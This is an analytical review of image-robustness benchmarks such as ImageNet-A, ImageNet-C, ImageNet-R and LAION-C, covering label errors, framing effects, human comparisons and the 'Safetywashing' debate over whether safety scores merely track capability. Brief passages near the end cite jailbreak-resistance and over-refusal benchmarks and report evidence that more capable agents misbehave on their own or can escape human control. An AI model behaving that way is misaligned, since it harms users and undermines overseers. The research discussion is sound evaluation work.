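In Meta's experiments with MAE, the benefit of a larger network depended heavily on how it was trained. Meta trained supervised transformers as baselines, and between the smallest and the largest, accuracy rose only from 27.2% to 33.1% on ImageNet-A and from 49.4% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R. With MAE pretraining, the same increase in size raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 35.9% to 68.2%.

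### Reporting a score and acting on it

A score in a paper shows that researchers ran a test, but not that a bad result would have stopped the company from releasing the model. Evidence of that would be a minimum score set in advance or a release delayed by a poor result. The score tables in these papers compare each model with its rivals, and a model can beat its rivals without being good enough for a particular use. The abstract of *Perception Encoder* gives the robustness average and announces the model's release, but it does not connect the two.

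There is much better evidence that companies use the scores during development. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard CLIP recipe, changed one part of the training at a time, and tracked ImageNet accuracy and the six-set average. Adding a final training stage on larger images raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average by 1.4. Encoding each patch's position differently raised them by 0.3 and 0.9. Heavier data augmentation raised the average by 0.7 and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4.

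The team concluded that ImageNet accuracy depends more on the amount of data, while better training techniques can improve robustness. The first claim is hard to judge from experiments that kept the data fixed. On the second, the robustness average includes ImageNet-A, so part of its larger rise would happen with any general improvement in the model. Measuring effective robustness would separate that part from gains specific to robustness.

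Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R when designing MoE-ViE. The model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each part of an image. In a small version, replacing the ordinary design with this one raised accuracy from 67.5% to 72.9% on ImageNet, from 73.7% to 80.0% on ImageNet-R and from 27.8% to 40.4% on ImageNet-A.

Choosing a model's design partly by its ImageNet-A score is a sensible use of the benchmark, and it affects real models more than reporting the score in an appendix does. But the model's final ImageNet-A score is then no longer an independent check. Testing on a newly collected version of ImageNet-A would show how much that matters, as ImageNetV2 did for the original ImageNet validation images.

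### What companies choose to show

A benchmark score that a company leaves out of its paper is not necessarily a bad one. Google omitted ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R from its main zero-shot table for SigLIP 2, but in Meta's comparison the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 90.5% on ImageNet-A and 96.6% on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R score was the highest of any model in that comparison, including Meta's own. Meta also reported SigLIP 2's ImageNet-C score, which was worse than those of several rivals.

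The absence of the robustness sets from *TIPSv2* is harder to explain. Google designed the model partly for tasks such as marking the outlines of objects and estimating depth, and *TIPSv2* acknowledges that it does less well on ImageNet classification. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 80.7%, compared with 85.4% for the largest Perception Encoder. The robustness sets might have made the model look worse, or the team might have considered them irrelevant to its purpose.

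Authors also choose which results to emphasise. MoE-ViE-H trails the largest Perception Encoder slightly on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and leads only on ImageNet-A, but the discussion of these results singles out ImageNet-A. The paper includes the full table, but a reader who skips it will get a more favourable impression of the model.

Outside researchers often cannot check the training data. Of the 3.5 billion image-text pairs used to pretrain MoE-ViE, 1.5 billion are proprietary. Bolya and colleagues describe Google's JFT-3B as "likely tuned for ImageNet". Without access to such collections, other researchers cannot remove near-copies of the test images or count the drawings in the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with LAION, so it is unclear how much ImageNet-R differs from what these models were trained on.

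The adoption table covers only well-known image models, so it cannot show what share of the three companies' papers uses the tests. It does show that Meta has kept using ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R for five years, long after they stopped being difficult for its best models.

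## Checks on the tests: labels, framing, human viewers and field data

The best models now misclassify about 7% of ImageNet-A and 3% to 4% of ImageNet-R, so a modest number of wrong labels could account for most of their remaining errors. Researchers have checked the labels. They have also tested how much of the difficulty comes from framing, how well people recognize distorted pictures, and whether progress on ImageNet carries over to practical tasks.

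### Wrong labels

Any filter that keeps the images a classifier gets wrong will also collect mislabelled ones. If a picture of a fox has the label "lynx", a classifier that answers "fox" counts as wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using 66 classifiers and new labels that another group had produced by hand for ImageNet's validation images. According to the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and the share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed.

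Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in a collection, $f$ the share of all images that pass the filter, and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that pass. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is then

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

With $\theta=0.61$, $\pi=0.111$ and $f=0.038$, the share of mislabelled images that passed, $c$, is about 21%. About 1.7% of the correctly labelled images passed, so a mislabelled image was roughly 12 times as likely to pass.

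Guo also imitated ImageNet-A's filter on the validation images of its 200 classes, and the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. This figure is only a rough guide because ImageNet-A's photographs came from other websites, but it suggests that ImageNet-A could have had a serious labelling problem if the graduate students had not selected its images by hand.

The released set is much cleaner. A volunteer checked 200 of its photographs for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and could judge the labels of 140. Of those, 10% were wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet itself. The other 60 were unclear, so the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be from 7% to 37%. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, jointly called 4% of a larger sample mislabelled, but they caught only one of the 14 errors the volunteer found.

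Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, who made the new ImageNet labels, estimated the errors in other test sets from the agreement between two models. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer for 3,541 ImageNet-A photographs, and 14.80% of these shared answers contradicted the label. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, 2.57% of shared answers were wrong by the new labels. The group attributes the difference to labelling errors:

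$$(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3{,}541\approx 433$$

That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A. For ImageNet-R, the same method gives 456 of 30,000 images, or 1.5%.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out images on which the two models disagree. That holds only if the models make the same mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. This is doubtful because many kinds of network misclassify the ImageNet-A photographs, so the true number could be below 433.

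If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, a model that always identified the right object would score about 90%, but Meta's MoE-ViE-H scores 93.2%. The share of wrong labels may be closer to 5%, or models may match some of the wrong labels. The usual scoring makes such matches easier because it limits predictions to ImageNet-A's 200 classes, so a model cannot choose a correct class outside them. Either way, a half-point lead near the top is very weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

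Wrong labels can't explain the original failures. Even if 16% of the labels were wrong, the ResNet-50 that scored 2% would have missed nearly all of the correctly labelled photographs.

ImageNet-C repeats every wrong ImageNet label in 75 corrupted copies, and these labels favour models that learned from ImageNet. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models on ordinary ImageNet, accepting any class that annotators had found in a picture, GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05. Comparisons on ImageNet-C between zero-shot and ImageNet-trained models are therefore probably unfair to the zero-shot models.

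### Zooming and cropping

The standard preparation for an ImageNet network shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels. A small animal in a large landscape ends up as a few dozen pixels. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by giving networks 324 versions of each picture, combining 36 sizes with nine positions.

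Enlarging ImageNet-A's photographs and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, because the objects tend to be in the middle. When any zoom level was allowed, accuracy was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst other position. On ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the difference was at most about five points.

Taesiri and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 classified 66.68% of ImageNet-A images correctly in at least one of the 324 versions. With 200 classes, 324 independent random guesses would include the right answer $1-(199/200)^{324}\approx 80\%$ of the time, so this result doesn't show that framing explains two thirds of the errors. With only the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 reached 55.68%, compared with 18% for guessing, which is better evidence that framing matters. However, the team chose those versions after seeing which ones worked,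 and a user would not know which of the 36 answers to believe.

Cropping by hand gives a cleaner estimate. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each ImageNet-A photograph. The volunteers removed 127 pictures that showed several classes or that they could not recognise even knowing the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance. The team then tested networks on the cropped images.

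| Network | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped object (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 25 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.9 | 34.8 | 31 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 18 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 59.6 | 27 |

(AdvProp is a training method that uses adversarial examples as extra training images.)

Framing therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of these networks' errors. Cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object, so the team repeated the ResNet-50 test with the objects kept at about their original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, which suggests that removing the background produced about two thirds of the gain and enlarging the object produced the rest.

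Most of the errors remain after cropping, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that the objects themselves are hard for networks. The human test in the same study supports it too. Two people who had practised on the 200 classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 cropped objects, taken from a set that ResNet-50 still got entirely wrong. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6% on the full set of 3,286. (Two other people failed the qualifying test, so the human scores come from the better half of a group of four.)

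How much framing matters for safety depends on the system. Many practical systems first detect objects and then classify each one. When the team built ResNeXt-101 into such a detector, its ImageNet-A accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 7.4% for the classifier alone on images of the same size. ImageNet-A scores for a classifier alone may therefore understate how well such a system performs. But small objects against unusual backgrounds are a real hazard on the road, so a safety test can reasonably include them.

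### People and networks under distortion

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of 2018 "decidedly subhuman" without testing people on their images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 90 observers with 52 networks on the same 17 test sets. The observers completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, an observer saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. Twelve of the test sets contained images altered by changes such as noise, low contrast or blur. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes and similar changes of style.

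The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, and Noisy Student beat the human average by a large margin. The amount of training data mattered more than the architecture. Adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to ordinary damage, and rotating a picture 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

The team showed people each image for 200 milliseconds to allow a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. People would probably have scored higher with more time. The result is good evidence that networks had caught up with people who get only a glance at an image, but a radiologist or a driver can often look for longer.

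Equal accuracy can also hide very different mistakes. To compare them, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If two observers are each right 95% of the time, $p_e=0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. If half of each observer's errors fall on the same images, $p_o$ is 0.95 and $\kappa$ is about 0.47. If they share no errors, $p_o$ is still 0.90, but $\kappa$ is slightly below zero.

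*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this kind of data after sorting the distortions by how hard people found them. In 11 of 65 conditions, people did not score clearly above chance, so these conditions provide little evidence about whether networks see as people do. In the conditions that people could handle, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. ImageNet-C's severity levels have not been checked against human performance in this way, so some of its harshest images may be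 impossible for anyone to recognise.

Networks and people make different errors, which has mixed consequences for safety. A person supervising a network can catch mistakes that people would not make, but will find it hard to predict when the network will fail, because pictures that look easy to a person may be hard for the network. Even an accuracy score above the human average doesn't help predict these failures.

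### Practical datasets

A more direct check is to test networks on pictures that people collected to solve a practical problem. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six such datasets, including pictures from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of the six, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

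This study compared networks by ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about the robustness scores. Among standard networks, scores on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R rise largely because ImageNet accuracy rises. The part of a good robustness score that comes from ImageNet accuracy may be of little use to someone with a wildlife camera.

The study also found that data augmentation improved performance on some tasks even when better architectures did not. Work on ImageNet-C produced several augmentation methods, so it may have helped practical systems even if the scores themselves are poor predictors. But this finding doesn't help a hospital choose which network to buy.

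WILDS, a benchmark released in 2020 by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, collects datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as a change to a new hospital, a new camera or a later year. Miller and colleagues took their satellite, wildlife and tumour images from it. They found that accuracy under familiar conditions predicted accuracy on later satellite images well, but was a poor predictor of how tumour detectors would perform at a new hospital.

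Together these studies weaken the claim that a robustness score on ImageNet classes identifies the better classifier for a safety-critical job. Hendrycks and colleagues' own storefront and clothing tests had already given reason to doubt it, since no method helped on every shift. A poor ImageNet-C score is still a useful warning about a system that will work in fog or poor light, but even a system with a good score needs testing on pictures from the place where it will run.

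### LAION-C

Web-trained models have already met blur, noise and compression damage, so Fanfei Li and colleagues designed LAION-C around six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
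- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

The group merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people could take the test. They chose 273 validation images for each class, excluding any that showed two of the 16. Applying six distortions at five intensities to each image produced 131,040 pictures. The group set the intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would be reduced to guessing at the highest level.

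Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the 2021 experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities; random guessing would give 6.25%.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA-02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
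| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Each student saw only two of the distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six students on each one.

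The two EVA models beat the average person on nearly every LAION-C distortion, even though the distortions were new to them. This is partial evidence against the criticism that prompted LAION-C, which was that web-trained models did well on ImageNet-C only because they had seen similar distortions in training. The models' progress since ResNet-50 must be at least partly general.

The models outperform people most on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, two of which hide most of the object. Even the mildest stickers cover about 66% of the object, and the strongest cover about 92%. Li and colleagues think the models probably use what remains of the background. If so, high scores on stickers come partly from relying on the background, which lowers scores on ImageNet-A.

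To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information, the group trained a large vision transformer on the distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Models therefore have room to improve on these distortions, although a model trained this way may rely on cues that people would never use.

LAION-C separates strong models better than ImageNet-C does, but the two rank them in broadly similar ways. Across 40 models, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs come in the same order on both. ImageNet-C is still better suited to safety work in one respect, because it includes conditions that cars meet on the road, such as fog, while LAION-C uses artificial distortions such as mosaics. An engineer wants the car to recognise a cyclist in fog whether or not the training data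 included fog. ImageNet-C therefore remains a valid test of performance in known bad conditions, even though models' familiarity with its corruptions makes it a poor test of generalisation to unknown ones.

### Factor labels and other successors

Some researchers have labeled existing images instead of collecting harder ones. Meta's ImageNet-X, by Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, labels ImageNet's validation images by factors such as pose, background and object size, so users can see which conditions accompany a model's errors. This addresses a weakness of ImageNet-A, which combines many causes of failure in one score.

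Volkov and colleagues added similar labels in 2026, including one for renditions. Among images with a single correct class, 410 show a toy, drawing or other rendition. Accuracy on these was lower than on single-class images overall by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, 7.3 for DINOv3 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4, though the last drop is close to the sampling error for so few images. These results support ImageNet-R's premise that renditions are harder for classifiers, and they come from images that nobody collected to test it. But the drops are far smaller than ResNet-50's 56 points on ImageNet-R, perhaps because the models are newer and ImageNet's few renditions are easier.

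Taesiri and colleagues instead built a harder set, ImageNet-Hard, with 10,980 images from seven datasets. An OpenAI CLIP model had misclassified all 324 zoomed versions of each image. The best classifier they tested on the set scored 39%. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but many labeling errors remained. About half of the set comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those images with a clear annotation have no correct label.

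Correcting the labels had little effect on the rankings. When Guo accepted only classes that the annotators had found in the pictures, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Corrections can have a larger effect on conclusions about robustness. With corrected answers for the whole set, some supplied by AI judges, the effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

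New corruption tests mostly extend ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C alongside ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 three-dimensional corruptions that RobustBench also adopted. It also tests networks on new photographs by applying ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to ImageNetV2.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 kinds of alteration to pictures for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models can sometimes guess an answer from the question alone, so besides mCE the benchmark measures how much of the picture's contribution to accuracy an alteration destroys. Qwen models, which start with high accuracy, tend to have a better mCE, while InternVL3.5 does better on the second measure.

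## Do robustness scores measure anything beyond general capability?

Among standard networks, scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R rise largely because ImageNet accuracy rises. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for the same pattern in benchmarks from across AI safety research. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, and Basart had worked on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so the two were partly judging their own earlier work.

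### How the study measures capability

The group ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then found the table's first principal component, which is the set of weights $w$ that makes the models' weighted total scores vary the most:

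$$w=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\text{Var}(Bw),\qquad \text{capability}_i=(Bw)_i$$

The weighted total is the model's capability score, which ranges from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model. The score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table. If the 12 tests were unrelated, it would account for about a fifth by chance. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had no chat training, the score accounted for 78.3%.

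The next step was to compare the capability scores with each safety score, with every safety score arranged so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ models, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the group called anything below 0.40 low. Some results for chat models:

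| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
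| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The researchers chose which benchmarks to include and left out areas such as anomaly detection, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole field. They also say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

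### What the study found for image models

Ren and colleagues mostly studied language models, but they also tested ImageNet-A. Across 63 standard networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A had a rank correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on ImageNet. They conclude that ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models but is now largely indistinguishable from overall performance. They did not test ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R.

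*Safetywashing* cites AugMix and the ImageNet-R paper as work that improved robustness without necessarily improving general capability. It also says that early corruption research proposed metrics that control for capability, and that later work "drifted away from these metrics", which made safetywashing possible. Its example of the drift is OpenAI's CLIP paper, which is an odd choice because OpenAI controlled for capability by comparing CLIP with a ResNet-101 of the same ImageNet accuracy. The later Meta papers that report plain mCE and plain ImageNet-A accuracy fit the description better.

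The 0.979 figure is narrower than the language results because the group measured capability for images by ImageNet accuracy alone. It shows that ImageNet-A tracks one other test, not a component drawn from many. CLIP and the ResNet-101 tie on ImageNet but are far apart on ImageNet-A. That gap could reflect robustness or general capability that ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture, and a single capability test can't distinguish between them.

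A correlation this high also can't rule out a method that departs sharply from the usual pattern. With 63 networks, one could rank 29 places higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, and the correlation would still be 0.979 if the others kept their relative order.

For contrast, Ren and colleagues measured accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks and found that it had a correlation of −0.418 with ImageNet accuracy. But they used different networks for this test, all adversarially trained and most of them ResNets trained against attacks of different strengths. Training against stronger attacks tends to raise resistance to attack and lower ordinary accuracy, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. The choice of networks may therefore explain part of the difference between 0.979 and −0.418.

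### A worked example from ImageNet-C

The ranking of the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's first results table depends heavily on the metric. The table below gives each network's scores, with ranks in brackets (1 is best). The last column is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, calculated from the published error rates.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
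|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 (1) | 76.7 (1) | 105.0 (3) | 51 (1) |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 (2) | 81.6 (2) | 111.1 (4) | 48 (2) |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 (3) | 88.9 (4) | 122.9 (6) | 41 (4) |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 (4) | 84.7 (3) | 103.9 (2) | 47 (3) |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 (5) | 93.5 (5) | 123.3 (7) | 38 (5) |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 (6) | 104.4 (7) | 117.9 (5) | 31 (7) |
| AlexNet | 43.5 (7) | 100.0 (6) | 100.0 (1) | 37 (6) |

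Between clean error and mCE, four networks differ by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 4. Between clean error and relative mCE, they add up to 62. The two correlations are

$$\rho_{\text{mCE}}=1-\frac{6\times 4}{7\times 48}\approx 0.93,\qquad \rho_{\text{relative}}=1-\frac{6\times 62}{7\times 48}\approx -0.11$$

ImageNet-C looks like a capability test when scored by mCE but like a measure of something else when scored by relative mCE, even though the images, networks and predictions are the same.

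Relative mCE and the share of clean accuracy kept both control for clean accuracy, the first by subtraction and the second by division. The correlation for the share is again 0.93, so a benchmark designer who wanted a low correlation could get one here by choosing to subtract. Controlling for clean accuracy is therefore not enough reason to prefer relative mCE.

Seven old networks are weak evidence, and the rank correlation of −0.11 between clean error and relative mCE is especially fragile. AlexNet alone contributes 36 of the 62 in the sum of squared rank differences, and without it the correlation is 0.43. Adding the two DenseNets and two ResNeXts from the same paper to the original seven raises the correlation to about 0.69, while the correlation between clean error and mCE rises slightly, to 0.97.

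The correlations are different again for newer models. Across the five strong encoders in Meta's 2025 comparison, described earlier, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.80 with ImageNet-A, about 0.97 with ImageNet-R and only 0.30 with ImageNet-C. Five models are even weaker evidence than seven, and these five are within two points of one another on ImageNet, so other differences can more easily change their ranking. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the earlier correlation of 0.979 for ImageNet-A also applies to ImageNet-C.

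Ren and colleagues found the same dependence on the metric for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. For image models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.985 for the Brier score but only 0.152 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Plain mCE mixes clean accuracy with sensitivity to corruption in much the same way.

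### The case for leaving it to scale

In the NeurIPS 2024 conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should prioritise metrics that do not correlate highly with scale, because larger models will probably improve scores on the other metrics anyway and safety researchers have limited time and money. The paper draws on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of it.

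The history of ImageNet-A fits this argument fairly well. The best data augmentation in the original paper reached only 7.3% accuracy, while Noisy Student soon reached 83.7% with a far larger network and more images. A safety researcher who spent 2019 designing augmentations for ImageNet-A would have contributed little to the scores reached a year later.

A second argument is that extra capability can do harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that come as a side effect of work on a safety metric. A more intelligent system may avoid more accidents, but it may also be more dangerous if someone misuses it or people lose control of it. In the WMDP results, for example, the more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A method that raises safety and capability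 together therefore has an unclear effect on total risk.

Companies can also use scores that correlate with general capability to look more responsible than they are, and researchers can use them to win safety grants. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety metric for its Gemma models, although that part has a correlation of 0.77 with capability and its makers intended it only as a comparison. There is much less evidence that the ImageNet sets have been misused in this way. By 2026 Meta was listing two of them under general image classification rather than safety.

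### Replies

A property can matter for safety and still improve with scale. Passengers in a driverless car don't care whether its accuracy came from a clever training method or a bigger network. Ren and colleagues do not deny this. Their argument is about which research deserves credit and funding. A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can be useless for deciding that and still help a regulator or buyer judge whether a particular system is good enough.

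*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) would exclude the ImageNet sets for another reason. It defines safety benchmarks as tests of a model's potential to cause harm, in contrast to tests of how well it does a task. On that definition, GPT-5 may be less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon. All three ImageNet sets clearly test how well a model does a task. But the two kinds of test overlap when failing at the task causes the harm, as it does for the car.

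Nor does a high correlation show that scale will solve the problem. Rank correlation measures order and ignores the size of the gains, so it could be perfect even if the best model scored 12% and the worst 10%. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a useful scale here, the "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. CLIP's 77.1% on ImageNet-A in 2021 is 0.64 nines, and the 93.2% of Meta's MoE-ViE-H in 2026 is 1.17. Five years of progress added about half a nine. Wrong labels would hide much of any further gain on this particular set, but a system that needs four nines cannot count on getting them soon just because the trend is upward.

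Another objection is that a correlation among past models reflects how those models were developed rather than a property of the benchmark. The more capable models may also be newer and have had more safety training, in which case safety and capability would rise together even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues' tables show how much the choice of models matters. The correlation between capability and scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, is −0.32 among base models and 0.29 among chat models. For plain harmful requests from HarmBench, it is −0.66 among base models and −0.18 among chat models. Ren and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they recommend rechecking the correlations whenever training techniques change.

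An experiment is better than a correlation for testing whether a benchmark measures more than general capability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests giving a model different personality traits and checking whether its safety score changes while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stays the same. If so, the safety benchmark probably measures something other than capability.

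Training ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C by 23 points and barely changed its clean error. So mCE can change substantially for reasons other than clean accuracy, even though it correlates at 0.93 with clean error across networks. The same training hardly helped on ImageNet-A, which is a good reason to treat the two sets differently.

### Later studies of safety benchmarks

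*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, partly confirms Ren and colleagues' findings. It tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Privacy and unsafe behaviour scores had a strong negative correlation with capability, so a company could not improve them just by building a more capable model.

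By contrast, scores on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were strongly and inversely related to scores on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. This is what one would expect if some models are more cautious than others, and it shows that a safety benchmark can measure a difference in behaviour that isn't just capability.

Desai and colleagues also used shared topic and shared scoring format together to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate, and format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). They tested no image models, but the finding is relevant to the ImageNet-A result. ImageNet-A and ImageNet both score a network by how often it correctly names the object in a photograph, and their classes overlap. Some of the 0.979 may come from that shared design.

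*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, and its results look much like the ImageNet-C example. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly passes, correlated with it at only 0.16.

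Neither metric is safe to use alone. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models, and one that always answers "safe" gets perfect specificity. A metric can therefore have a low correlation with capability and still give a useless policy a good score.

The same study shows that correlations based on a few models can be unreliable. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The ImageNet-C correlation of −0.11 also comes from seven models, so the true correlation could be substantially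 positive or negative.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several agent benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. This evidence supports Ren and colleagues' advice to look for problems that scale will not fix, but it does not cover image classifiers.

### How Hendrycks's view changed

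In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called robustness essential for safety-critical systems, and they also suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure of progress in representation learning than clean error. Representation learning means learning useful features from data, so they were recommending ImageNet-C as a measure of general capability as well as safety. They used relative mCE to try to separate robustness from general capability.

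In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed robustness first among four problems for safety research. They argued that existing massive datasets were "not enough", because models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in rare situations on the road. They wanted harsher tests, with extreme shifts that cause large drops in accuracy. Larger models and datasets later produced most of the gains on the ImageNet sets. But Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues were concerned with much rarer and stranger events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down, and high scores on ImageNet-A do not show that scaling lets models handle those.

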